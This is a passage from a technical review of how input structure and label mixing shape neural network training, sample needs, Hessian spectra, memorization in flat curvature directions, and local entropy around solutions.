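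The later course differs, because the student cannot recover the latent variables exactly. Gaussian equivalence, a result that replaces the inputs with simpler Gaussian ones, implies that $x$ behaves like a linear function of $c$ plus independent noise for the student's hidden units. If $f$ is the sign function, the linear part contributes 64 percent of each component's variance and the noise 36 percent. A student with as many units as the teacher would learn the rule perfectly if it were trained on $c$ itself, but it retains some test error when trained on $x$. That error increases with $D/N$, probably because the noise averages out better when many components depend on few variables. Extra hidden units help less than they do with independent inputs.

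Arpit and colleagues had found that real data contains easy and hard examples. Goldt and colleagues also used the model to test where this difference comes from. They repeated the one-epoch experiment on CIFAR-10 and three artificial data sets, then shuffled the labels of each.

| Inputs | Source of the labels | Easy and hard examples? | After shuffling the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | True classes | Yes | No |
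| Independent Gaussian numbers | Teacher applied to the inputs | No | No |
| Made from latent variables | Teacher applied to the inputs | Yes | No |
| Made from latent variables | Teacher applied to the latent variables | Yes | No |

Easy and hard examples appeared only when the inputs had structure and the labels followed a rule. With shuffled labels, the results for all kinds of input seemed to coincide once Goldt and colleagues allowed for differences in training accuracy. This disagrees slightly with Arpit and colleagues, who found that real images with random labels still departed from the pattern expected by chance.

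These calculations follow one training method, which uses each example once, and don't describe the solutions that this method fails to reach. Researchers can study all the solutions in a version with binary weights.

### A second threshold as the network grows

In *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) gave each example $D$ independent Gaussian latent variables and labeled it by applying a binary teacher perceptron to those variables. The student receives $N$ features, each the sign of a random weighted sum of the latent variables, and combines them with weights of $+1$ or $-1$. For a given set of examples, increasing $N$ makes the student larger and lowers the load $\alpha=P/N$ without changing the task.

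Suppose there are 2,000 examples and 1,000 latent variables. In the limit of large networks, the calculated capacity for this ratio is a load of 1.045, so solutions appear when the student has about 1,910 weights. These solutions are isolated or belong to small clusters. Dense regions of solutions that extend over large distances appear only when the load falls to about 0.906, or 2,210 weights. Baldassi and colleagues call this the local-entropy transition and locate it with the simpler calculation based on maximum-margin solutions, as for coin-flip labels.

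When there are far fewer examples than latent variables, the two thresholds approach their values for coin-flip labels, which are 0.833 and, by the same method, about 0.73. With two examples per latent variable, both are about a quarter higher. The rule therefore makes the data easier to fit, but there is still a range of network sizes where solutions exist without a large dense region.

Baldassi and colleagues ran experiments with 201 latent variables and three examples for each, and none of the algorithms they tested fitted the data in this range. These included simulated annealing, which changes the weights at random and gradually becomes less likely to accept changes that add errors, and several faster methods designed for binary weights. The threshold is estimated rather than proven, and the true load is probably slightly higher.

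Even in very large student networks, isolated solutions remain exponentially more numerous than solutions in dense regions, and they have higher test error. Simulated annealing could find isolated solutions in small networks, where its test error matched the theoretical value for typical solutions. The faster algorithms found solutions in the dense regions, which predicted new labels much better. When the labels follow a rule, test error therefore depends strongly on which solutions an algorithm finds, even though all solutions fit the training data equally well.

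Networks with continuous weights may also have solutions that training can't find. Baldassi and colleagues trained a network with nine hidden units on 10,005 examples made from 2,001 latent variables. Below about 3,600 weights, stochastic gradient descent failed on more than half of the data sets. Separate runs near this size ended at weights that were well apart. They should have ended at almost the same weights if the solution space was shrinking to a point, so the distance between them suggests that solutions still existed at sizes where training could no longer find them. As the network grew, the solutions that training found moved further apart, and the loss rose more slowly around them.

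### When the rule follows the directions of large variance

The latent variables in these models all have the same variance, but real data vary much more in some directions than in others. A rule that depends on the directions of large variance should be easier to learn. d’Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems*, using a model where they could change how closely the rule aligned with these directions and leave everything else the same.

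The input components fall into blocks, and every component in a block has the same variance. In the main example, a tenth of the components are strong, with ten times the variance of the others. A linear teacher sets the labels as the sign of $\beta\cdot x$. The variance of the teacher's weights is 100 times larger on the strong components than on the others in the aligned case, and 100 times smaller in the misaligned case. The strong components account for 99 percent of the variation in $\beta\cdot x$ in the aligned case and 1 percent in the misaligned case, compared with 10 percent when all components have the same variance. The student has a fixed layer of random features and a trained output layer.

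| Case | Share of inputs with large variance | Their share of the teacher's score | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10% | 99% | Falls earliest, to the lowest value |
| Equal variances | None | Not applicable | Intermediate |
| Misaligned | 10% | 1% | Usually highest |

The total variance of the inputs and of the teacher's score is the same in all three cases, so the differences in error come from alignment and the spread of variance. d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the errors with the replica method, and simulations with 100 input components agreed closely. In the aligned case, the task behaves as if the inputs had about a tenth of their actual dimensions.

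Misaligned structure did help in one case. When d'Ascoli and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels and trained with the squared loss, very large student networks did better on misaligned inputs than on inputs with equal variances. They suggest that the strong but irrelevant components acted as regularization, limiting how closely the networks fit the wrong labels.

Alignment also changed the size at which the student could fit the training data, but only with the logistic loss. With the squared loss, the training error reached zero when the number of features equaled the number of examples, whatever the alignment. Fitting exact target values means solving one linear equation per example, and the number of unknowns needed does not depend on the values. The logistic loss only requires the signs to be right, and the training loss came close to zero at a smaller size for aligned data and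 a larger size for misaligned data. The logistic loss also gave lower test error than the squared loss on easy tasks, and its advantage grew with alignment.

To check these results on real images, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the same kind of network to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They kept the 100 directions of largest variance and compared three ways of scaling them. The original variances gave the aligned case, because the directions of largest variance in these images are also the most useful for the task. Making all variances equal removed this advantage, and making the weakest directions the strongest reversed it. Test error rose in that order, as the theory predicts. Since the images and labels stayed the same, the rescaling alone made the task harder.

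More recent papers also study alignment in simple models. *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features under Spiked Covariance* (2024) covers networks with random features, and *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) links alignment in regression to both harmless and severe overfitting.

### How many examples gradient descent needs

Random features stay fixed during training, whereas a real network can turn its hidden units toward the directions that matter. This takes examples, and structure in the inputs can reduce the number. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, analyzed labels of the form

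$$y=g(u\cdot x)+\text{noise},$$

where the direction $u$ and the function $g$ are both unknown. The rule depends on one direction out of $N$, so most of the problem is to find it.

A hidden unit with random initial weights has an overlap $m$ of about $1/\sqrt N$ with $u$. How strongly the gradient pulls it toward $u$ depends on the information exponent $s$ of the function $g$. This is the degree of the lowest term, apart from the constant, in the expansion of $g$ in Hermite polynomials, which for Gaussian inputs are uncorrelated with one another. For example, $g(z)=z$ has $s=1$, $z^2$ has $s=2$, and $z^3-3z$ has $s=3$. The pull is proportional to $m^{s-1}$, so for large $s$ it is extremely weak at the start. A finite number of examples adds random error of about $\sqrt{N/P}$ to the gradient. The pull exceeds this error when

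$$P\gtrsim N\,m^{-2(s-1)},$$

which for $m=1/\sqrt N$ gives $P\gtrsim N^s$. Earlier work had proved that this many examples, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for inputs without structure when $s\ge3$.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues then gave the inputs a "spike", one direction $\theta$ in which the variance is $1+\kappa$ times that in the others. If $\theta$ is close enough to $u$, the spike increases the initial overlap, measured in units of the data's standard deviation, to about $\sqrt{\kappa/N}$. Since the pull depends on a power of this overlap, even a moderate increase can mean that the network needs many fewer examples.

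They describe the spike by two exponents, with $\kappa\approx N^{b}$ for its size and $u\cdot\theta\approx N^{-a}$ for its alignment with the rule. Perfect alignment is $a=0$, and $a=\tfrac12$ is what two random directions would have. Up to logarithmic factors, the following numbers of examples are enough for a fixed accuracy:

$$P\approx\begin{cases}N^{s}&\text{if } b<a,\\ N^{1+(s-1)(1-2(b-a))}&\text{if } a<b<2a,\\ N^{1+(s-1)(1-b)}&\text{if } b>2a.\end{cases}$$

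These figures assume preconditioning, which multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix so that the spike does not dominate the updates. Without it, the guarantee requires $N^{2b}$ times as many examples. For a function with $s=4$, this gives:

| Inputs | Examples without preconditioning | Examples with preconditioning |
|---|---|---|
| No spike | $N^4$ | $N^4$ |
| Spike along the rule ($a=0$, $b=0.8$) | $N^{3.2}$ | $N^{1.6}$ |
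| Weaker spike in a random direction ($a=0.5$, $b=0.4$) | $N^{4.8}$ | $N^4$ |

With 100 input components, the drop from $N^4$ to $N^{1.6}$ is from 100 million examples to about 1,600, ignoring constant factors. In the last row, misaligned structure increases the number of examples in the guarantee, because the spike makes the directions unequal but is too weak and too far from $u$ to improve the initial overlap. These guarantees are upper bounds, so gradient descent may not need the extra examples. A strong enough spike can help even in a random direction, because a random direction still has a small overlap with $u$ that the spike amplifies.

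A companion paper by Jimmy Ba, Taiji Suzuki and others deals with perfect alignment. According to Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, it proves that a number of examples proportional to $N$ can be enough in that case, both for a network with one hidden layer and for a kernel method, which uses a fixed matrix like $K$. The fixed matrix is a handicap in other cases, such as when $g$ is a polynomial of high degree with a low information exponent. A network can then learn $g$ from fewer examples than any kernel method that treats all directions alike.

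Alignment helps only if the training method takes the unequal variances into account. Theoretical work often simplifies training by keeping each unit's weight vector at length 1. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that for $s>2$ and spikes of moderate size, a ReLU unit trained this way almost never finds $u$, even with unlimited data and a spike that points exactly along $u$. As the unit turns toward the spike, its outputs grow because the inputs vary more in that direction. The squared loss penalizes large outputs, and near the start this penalty outweighs the weak pull toward $u$, so the unit stays almost perpendicular to $u$. Dividing the unit's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalization does, removes the penalty and lets the unit turn toward $u$.

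## How do the inputs set the curvature around a solution?

A spike in the input covariance can help gradient descent find a solution. The covariance also affects how steeply the loss rises around that solution, and in a linear model it is the only thing that does.

### From gradients to curvature

Differentiating the squared loss twice with respect to the weights gives

$$H=\frac2P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Big[g_\mu g_\mu^{\top}-\big(y^\mu-f(w,x^\mu)\big)\nabla^2 f(w,x^\mu)\Big],$$

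where $g_\mu$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $\mu$. At an exact fit every output equals its label, so the second term vanishes. The Hessian is then twice the average of the outer products $g_\mu g_\mu^{\top}$. Each of these has curvature in only one direction, the one that changes the output on that example fastest. With fewer examples than weights, at least $N-P$ directions are therefore completely flat.

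In a linear model, $f=w\cdot x$ and the gradient is the input itself, so

$$H=\frac2P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}x^\mu (x^\mu)^{\top}=2C,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The labels have dropped out. True labels and coin-flip labels put the solution in different places, but the loss has the same shape around both.

Suppose the inputs have three components. In one data set the eigenvalues of the covariance are all 1, and in another they are 2.7, 0.27 and 0.03, which also sum to 3. A step $\delta$ away from the solution raises the loss by $\sum_i\lambda_i\delta_i^2$, where $\delta_i$ is the component of the step along eigenvector $i$. The loss therefore rises by 0.01 at a distance of $0.1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ along eigenvector $i$.

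| Eigenvalues of the covariance | Distance at which the loss reaches 0.01 | Relative volume of the low-loss region |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 |
| 2.7, 0.27, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.19, 0.58 | 6.8 |

The volume ratio is $1/\sqrt{2.7\times0.27\times0.03}\approx6.8$. For a given total, equal eigenvalues give the smallest region. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of weights, and would be about $10^{83}$ for 300 components in the same proportions. Common measures of sharpness disagree about this example, because the uneven data give a larger top eigenvalue, the same trace and a larger volume.

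Classifiers usually minimize the logistic loss or its multiclass version, and the Fisher information matrix then plays a similar role. It averages the outer products of the gradients of $\log p(c\,|\,x)$, the log-probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and weights the classes by the network's probabilities. The labels therefore affect it only through the parameters that training reaches. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) notes that the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix when a network fits its data perfectly.

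### The spectra of real data

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed exact Hessians for small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were much larger. Larger networks had more eigenvalues near zero but similar large ones, so they concluded that the near-zero eigenvalues depend on the size of the network and the large ones on the data. When they replaced the images with random inputs, the distribution of eigenvalues was very different both before and after training.

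They also trained networks to separate two Gaussian clouds of points in the plane. When they widened the clouds until they overlapped, the two largest eigenvalues grew by far more than they had varied across 5,000 random starting points. But widening the clouds changes more than the inputs, because the network can no longer fit all the labels. Under the logistic loss, an example's curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure, so overlapping clouds would raise the curvature even if the variance of the inputs stayed the same.

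In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found that in typical image data sets, the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix drop sharply at first, and the rest spread evenly over many powers of ten. The Hessian and Fisher matrix of a network trained on the data had the same pattern. They call such spectra "sloppy" because large changes to some combinations of weights barely affect the loss. They prove that the traces of both matrices are at most a constant times the trace of the input correlation matrix. This limits the total curvature but not how it spreads over the directions, so it does not prove that the spectra must have similar shapes. *Optimization and variability can coexist* describes a similar tail in a network with about 270,000 weights. The tail contained roughly as many eigenvalues between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001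 and 0.01, and it grew during training.

A sloppy spectrum also affects the path of training. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, found such spectra in photographs, text and recordings of birds. They also analyzed a linear model whose input correlation matrix has the eigenvalues $\lambda_i=e^{-(i-1)c}$. As in the analysis by Arora and colleagues, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along eigenvector $i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. With $c=0.5$ and a learning rate of $\eta=0.5$, 50 steps remove almost all the error in the first direction, but leave 76 percent of it in the tenth and 99.8 percent in the twentieth. Models with different initial weights therefore learn the same few directions and hardly change in the others.

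This could explain why very different networks make similar predictions as they train. Mao and colleagues recall an experiment on CIFAR-10 with networks of 0.6 million to 50 million weights, where 50 dimensions were enough to capture 98 percent of the differences between the networks' predictions throughout training. Limited flexibility can't be the reason, since such networks can also fit random labels. In the linear model, larger initial weights also tend to add dimensions because the starting points differ more, and longer training tends to add them because the models have time to move in the flatter directions.

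*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports that training paths stayed low-dimensional even for Gaussian inputs with nearly equal variances in all directions, so uneven inputs are not the only possible cause of low-dimensional paths. With those inputs, the architecture and training method affected the path more.

### What the labels change in a deeper network

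In a network with more than one layer, the gradients depend on the weights, and the weights depend on the labels. The smallest example is $f(x)=v\,(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a weight vector and $v$ a single weight. Take two inputs of length 1 that are 26 degrees apart, with inner product 0.9. As in the earlier example of two similar inputs, fitting the labels $(1,-1)$ takes much larger weights than fitting $(1,1)$, because the combined weights $vu$ must have a length of at least 4.47 for the first and at least 1.03 for the second.

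Suppose that the combined weights have this minimum length and that the layers share it equally, so that $v^2=\|u\|^2$. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are then those of the matrix with entries

$$v^2\,x_i\cdot x_j+\frac{y_iy_j}{v^2}.$$

| | Labels $(1,1)$ | Labels $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.9 and 0.1 |
| Two layers | 3.9 and 0.1 | 8.5 and 0.9 |

In all four cases, the steepest direction raises both outputs together, because the inputs are similar. The labels change how steep that direction is, because in a network with several layers, larger weights in one layer amplify changes in the others.

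Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, extend this to linear networks with $L$ layers. They assume that the layers are balanced, which means that consecutive layers match in size and direction, like $u$ and $v$ in the example. If $\lambda_C$ is the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance and $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a vector, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian satisfies

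$$\lambda_C\,\sigma^{2(L-1)}\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}\;\le\;L\,\lambda_C\,\sigma^{2(L-1)}.$$

Singh and colleagues use half the squared loss, so their eigenvalues are half of those in the table. In the example, the labels $(1,1)$ reach the upper bound and the labels $(1,-1)$ reach the lower one. Singh and colleagues found that the lower bound was close to the true value on real image data, where the variance differs greatly between directions. The upper bound was close on whitened images, which they had transformed to have equal variance in every direction.

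For whitened inputs and an exact fit, they derive an exact formula. If each label is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the class, and $m$ is the share of examples in the largest class, then

$$\lambda_{\max}=L\,\lambda_C^{1/L}\,m^{1-1/L}.$$

With four layers, variances of 1 and ten equal classes, the formula gives a sharpness of about 0.71. If half of the examples belong to one class, the sharpness is about 2.4. The labels affect the formula only through the size of the largest class, so shuffling them would not change the sharpness as long as the network could still fit them exactly. A linear network can fit them exactly when there are as many examples as input components.

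Singh and colleagues trained linear networks on 5,000 images from each of three data sets. On whitened images, the sharpness followed the predictions, which became more accurate as training progressed. The trend also held, with slightly different values, when they started from unbalanced weights or added a tanh nonlinearity. On the original images, the prediction failed, and the sharpness had no consistent relationship with the size of the largest class. The formula therefore works best when the inputs have no structure, and it leaves out the strong effect of the covariance of real images.

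Some of the unevenness in a Hessian comes from the network itself. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao et al., 2026) proved that the Hessian of a deep linear network has two groups of nonzero eigenvalues even when the inputs are whitened. If the initial weights are uniform, the larger eigenvalues are exactly $L$ times the smaller ones. Any of the $L$ layers can produce a change to the output that uses only directions the network already uses, and their contributions add up. Only one layer can produce a change that involves a new input or output direction. With 10 inputs, 16 outputs and a rule that uses four directions, there were 16 large eigenvalues and 72 small ones. The ratio also matched the depth in simulations of tanh networks with two to seven layers.

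Depth alone can therefore separate large eigenvalues from small ones. But it separates them by only a factor of seven, whereas Yang and colleagues observed a spread of many powers of ten, so the covariance of the inputs is a more plausible source of the long tail.

### Why memorized examples end up in flat directions

The Hessian is an average over examples, so a direction that is sharply curved for one example can be nearly flat overall. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and the gradient of each has a component of 1 along a shared direction. The gradient of a memorized example also has a component of 10 along a direction of its own. The curvature of the loss is then 2 on an ordinary example and $2(1+100)=202$ on a memorized one. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature is about 2 along the shared direction but only $2\times100/10{,}000=0.02$ along each memorized example's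 own direction.

Curvature is sometimes an unreliable sign of whether a model has memorized a particular example. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators and measured curvature with respect to the input image instead of the weights. The average curvature over a data set indicated how much a model had memorized, but the curvature for a single image was a poor predictor of whether the model would copy it.

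Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the average over many examples to remove memorized text from language models. They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights and public training data. The Fisher matrix of a weight matrix with a million entries has a trillion entries, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. It needs only two small matrices: $A$, the covariance of the signals that enter the weight matrix $W$, and $G$, the covariance of the gradients at its output. They estimated both from about 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $t_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $s_i$, then

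$$W=\sum_{i,j}\big(u_i^{\top}Wv_j\big)\,u_iv_j^{\top},$$

and the component $u_iv_j^{\top}$ has a curvature of about $s_it_j$.

Merullo and colleagues kept components in order of decreasing curvature until they made up at least 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for $G$ and 9 and 1 for $A$, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first makes up 72 percent of the total, so the edit removes the other three. The researchers edited two of the weight matrices in each of three late layers, 23 to 25, without further training.

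To test recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested well-known historical quotations. They compared the edit with two other methods. Balanced Subnet uses examples of the text to be forgotten to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other method removes the components of the weight matrices with the smallest singular values, without using curvature.

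| | Original model | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet | Smallest components dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

The curvature edit needs no list of text to forget, so it also suppressed quotations that Balanced Subnet had not trained on. But Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. Dropping the smallest components worked about as well in this model, which weakens the evidence that curvature is the best way to find memorized text. The curvature edit did better in a version with 1 billion weights, leaving 28 percent of the quotations compared with 40 percent.

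An image classifier gives a clearer test because the true labels are known. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10 percent random labels. After the edit, the model gave the random label for 3.5 percent of these images, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Dropping the smallest components instead removed as much memorization, but it recovered the true label for only 58.9 percent of the mislabeled images and raised accuracy on new images to only 67.8 percent.

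### What else the flat directions contain

The edit of the language model also damaged some other abilities.

| Task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. So low average curvature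 means that few examples depend on a direction, and that direction may support a useful skill or a memorized passage. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the edit erases memories permanently, since further training may bring them back.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show how a useful feature can get lost in this way. In their linear model, some input components predict the label and $d$ others are pure noise. Both kinds help to fit $n$ examples with partly wrong labels. Deleting the noise components after training reduces the test error by

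$$\text{(variance of the label noise)}\times\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $r$ is the number of useful components. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful components and 400 noise components, the reduction is about 0.68 times the variance. The edit can separate the two kinds only if a useful component has enough variance, in this case about 1.6 times that of a noise component. Below this threshold, the data mix them together, and removing low-variance directions removes some of the useful information too.

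### Random inputs and wrong labels

Bernstein and colleagues also separated the effect of unusual inputs from that of wrong labels. They trained one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of Gaussian noise with random labels, and another on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels changed to wrong ones. They calculated the exact Fisher matrix of each layer instead of using K-FAC.

In the first network, photographs accounted for most of the curvature in the steepest directions of the first layer, and noise images contributed mainly to the flattest ones. Keeping only the 45 steepest directions left accuracy near its maximum on photographs but below 30 percent on noise images. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on both kinds of image together.

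When some photographs had wrong labels, the correctly and incorrectly labeled ones contributed to the first layer's curvature in the same ratio across the spectrum. This fits the derivation for linear models, because changing a photograph's label doesn't change its pixels. However, keeping only the steepest directions reduced the network's fit to the wrong labels more than to the correct ones, and the network recovered some of the true labels. The covariance of the inputs may therefore set where the curvature lies, while the labels determine how the network uses those directions.

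The separation also depended on which examples Bernstein and colleagues used to compute the Fisher matrix. It was clearer when they used only correctly labeled examples, and it disappeared when they edited all the layers at once using the full training data.

### Why random labels can still give sharper solutions

Networks trained entirely on random labels usually reach sharper solutions than networks trained on true labels. This is a difference between networks, so it does not contradict the finding that memorization lies in flat directions, which comes from comparing directions within one network.

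The trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\frac2P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\|g_\mu\|^2,$$

which depends on the lengths of the gradients and not on whether they point the same way. If the network in the earlier example memorized all 10,000 examples, the trace would be 202 instead of 2, although the curvature along each private direction would still be only 0.02.

The largest eigenvalue can also rise. In the two-layer network with two similar inputs, opposite labels raised it from 3.9 to 8.5 because the weights had to be larger. The solution is sharper overall, but the network still fits the difficult labels by moving its weights along the flatter direction, which changes the two outputs in opposite ways and has a curvature of only 0.9.

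## Does a network trained on structured data have more good solutions nearby?

Two solutions with the same Hessian can have very different numbers of good solutions around them, because farther from each solution the loss may rise faster or more slowly than the Hessian predicts. Bae and Jeong therefore estimated the local entropy of small trained networks at many distances, and compared data sets whose labels were mixed to different degrees.

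### How mixed are the labels?

Bae and Jeong measure mixing by looking at each example's nearest neighbors. For each of 512 training examples, they find the $k$ most similar other examples and count how many have a different label. If $C_k$ is the share of such mismatches over the whole data set, the complexity of the data set is

$$C=\frac{1}{22\,q}\sum_{k=1}^{22}C_k .$$

Here $q$ is the share of mismatches expected from shuffled labels, about 0.501 for two equal classes, so shuffled labels have a complexity of 1 on average. The nearest neighbor counts in all 22 terms and the 22nd nearest in only one, so the measure depends most on very similar inputs. Similar inputs with different labels also reduced the capacity of a perceptron.

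Bae and Jeong varied the complexity in three ways:

- **Points in a square.** They scattered 512 points at random in a square and gave half of them each label. They then repeatedly swapped two opposite labels, with an adjustable preference for swaps that gave neighbors the same label. A weak preference left the labels finely mixed, and a strong one produced large blocks. They used 18 strengths and 60 data sets for each.
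- **Digits with flipped labels.** They shrank MNIST images to 10 by 10 pixels, labeled them odd or even, and flipped each label with a probability between 0 and 50 percent. The images stayed the same, so only the labels changed.
- **Pairs of digits.** They ranked all 45 pairs of digits by complexity and trained networks to separate 12 of them, spread evenly over the ranking. The complexity was 0.013 for 0 and 1, and 0.277 for 4 and 9. Here the images change along with the labels.

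All the networks had two hidden layers and about 2,500 weights, for a load of 0.2. For each data set, Bae and Jeong trained ten networks from different starting points and kept the first weights from each that classified every training example correctly.

### Estimating local entropy in a trained network

The distance $r$ between a trained network $\tilde w$ and another setting $w$ of its $N$ weights is $\|w-\tilde w\|/\sqrt N$, so at distance 1 the typical weight has changed by 1. The local entropy is

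$$\phi(r)=\frac1N\ln\Big\langle e^{-100\,L(w)}\Big\rangle_r ,$$

where the brackets average over all settings at distance $r$, and $L$ is the logistic loss plus a small penalty on large weights. A setting with a loss of 0.01 contributes about 0.37 to the average, and one with a loss of 0.1 only 0.00005. The total number of settings grows with distance in the same way for every data set, and the average leaves this growth out. The local entropy therefore reflects the share of settings at each distance that are good.

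Almost all directions away from a trained network lead to a high loss, so a random sample would miss the few that keep it low. Bae and Jeong start with 1,024 random directions and gradually introduce the factor $e^{-100L}$, where $L$ is the loss. At each stage they give more weight to directions with low loss, sometimes replace the low-weight directions with copies of the others, and then move every direction slightly at random. They multiply the average changes in weight from all the stages to get the estimate.

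For a perceptron with Gaussian inputs and random labels, the estimates approached the curve calculated with the replica method as the number of weights grew from 40 to 320. This is a fairly easy test, because it used 32,768 directions for at most 320 weights, and a perceptron's good settings form a single region. In the larger networks, 1,024 directions might miss good regions that are hard to reach.

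### Mixed labels shrink the good region close to the solution

In all three comparisons, the local entropy fell faster with distance when the labels were more mixed. Most of the difference arose close to the trained network. For points in a square, the slope of $\phi$ at short distances was steeply negative when the labels were finely mixed and much less steep when they formed large blocks. At larger distances, the slopes converged to a similar, weakly negative value.

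At distance 1, the sampled networks still classified about 93 percent of the training points correctly when the labels formed blocks, but only 59.8 percent when the labels were most mixed. In the comparison of digit pairs, the figures were 97.9 percent for 0 and 1 and 89.3 percent for 4 and 9. An accuracy of 59.8 percent is not far above guessing, so the sample at that distance probably contained no solutions, and the local entropy there reflects only differences among bad settings.

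This may help explain a result that appeared only with heavily randomized labels. When Bae and Jeong flipped many of the MNIST labels, the slope of $\phi$ was strongly negative near the solution, positive over a middle range of distances, and negative again further out. The share of settings that count as good therefore grew with distance over the middle range, although the networks did not recover their accuracy. One possible explanation, which Bae and Jeong did not test, is that the sample comes to consist mostly of networks whose predicted probabilities are near one half for every image. The MNIST network has only 20 output weights, and setting them close to zero brings the logistic loss to about 0.69 whatever the labels are. Only a longer step from the solution can shrink these weights enough. With random labels, networks with such small output weights may be the best available at that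 distance.

The pattern did not occur for any of the 12 digit pairs. Bae and Jeong conclude that random labels can change the landscape qualitatively, so a theory based on them may describe a geometry that natural tasks do not have. The evidence is only suggestive, because the most complex digit pair reached 0.277, far below the value of 1 for shuffled labels. A natural task with much more mixing might show the same pattern.

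The Hessian at the solution cannot explain why good settings disappear so quickly. Bae and Jeong consider $h(r)=-\phi'(r)/r$, where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. If the loss is a bowl with a fixed Hessian, $h$ is proportional to the average curvature of the directions that still count as good. Suppose half of these directions have a curvature of 1 and half a curvature of 3. The average is 2 near the solution and approaches 1 further out, because the steep directions drop out first. With a fixed Hessian, $h$ can therefore stay level or fall but cannot rise. In the trained networks $h$ rose before it fell, so the loss must become steeper away from the solution.

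Training stopped as soon as the networks fitted every example, so they were not exactly at a minimum, and the remaining slope might have distorted the measurement. Bae and Jeong cancelled the slope by taking steps of equal length in opposite directions. The curvature still rose with distance, by up to 0.42 with true MNIST labels (at a distance of 0.20) and by up to 3.51 with random labels (at a distance of 0.12).

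The paper proposes that each example rules out some directions at a certain distance, and that mixed labels cause many examples to do so at almost the same distance, but it does not test this directly. Its experiments cover only small networks of one type, and they measure distance in the raw weights without accounting for the larger weights that harder labels may require.

### The shape of the whole low-loss region

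Local entropy measures the surroundings of one solution, but not whether solutions from separate training runs lie in the same region. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* studies this question in a network with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU units. Each hidden unit receives its own 20 inputs, and the output weights are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, so the network has 1,000 adjustable weights.

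The researchers explored the weights with a simulation that follows the gradient and adds random kicks. A temperature sets the size of the kicks, and so how high the loss can rise. They began with Gaussian inputs and random labels at a load of 1.8, just below the load where gradient descent stops finding solutions. A separate calculation suggests that solutions exist up to a load of about 2.65.

At this load, solutions from different gradient descent runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, and the loss rose steeply on a straight line between them. At low temperature, simulations that started from one of these solutions never moved far from it. To look for indirect paths, the researchers ran two simulations at once from two solutions and penalized any step that left the pair farther apart than their closest distance so far. The two simulations met without misclassifying any training examples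 on the way. The solutions are therefore connected by winding paths that an ordinary simulation does not find.

The meeting points were more similar to one another than the starting points and had a lower loss, about 0.068 compared with 0.085. The researchers also tied groups of five solutions to their average and tightened the coupling until they merged. Merged points from separate groups had a similarity of about 0.90. The low-loss region appears to have a compact center with long spikes, and gradient descent ends up on the spikes. Small barriers remain on the straight lines between points in the center, so it is not completely flat.

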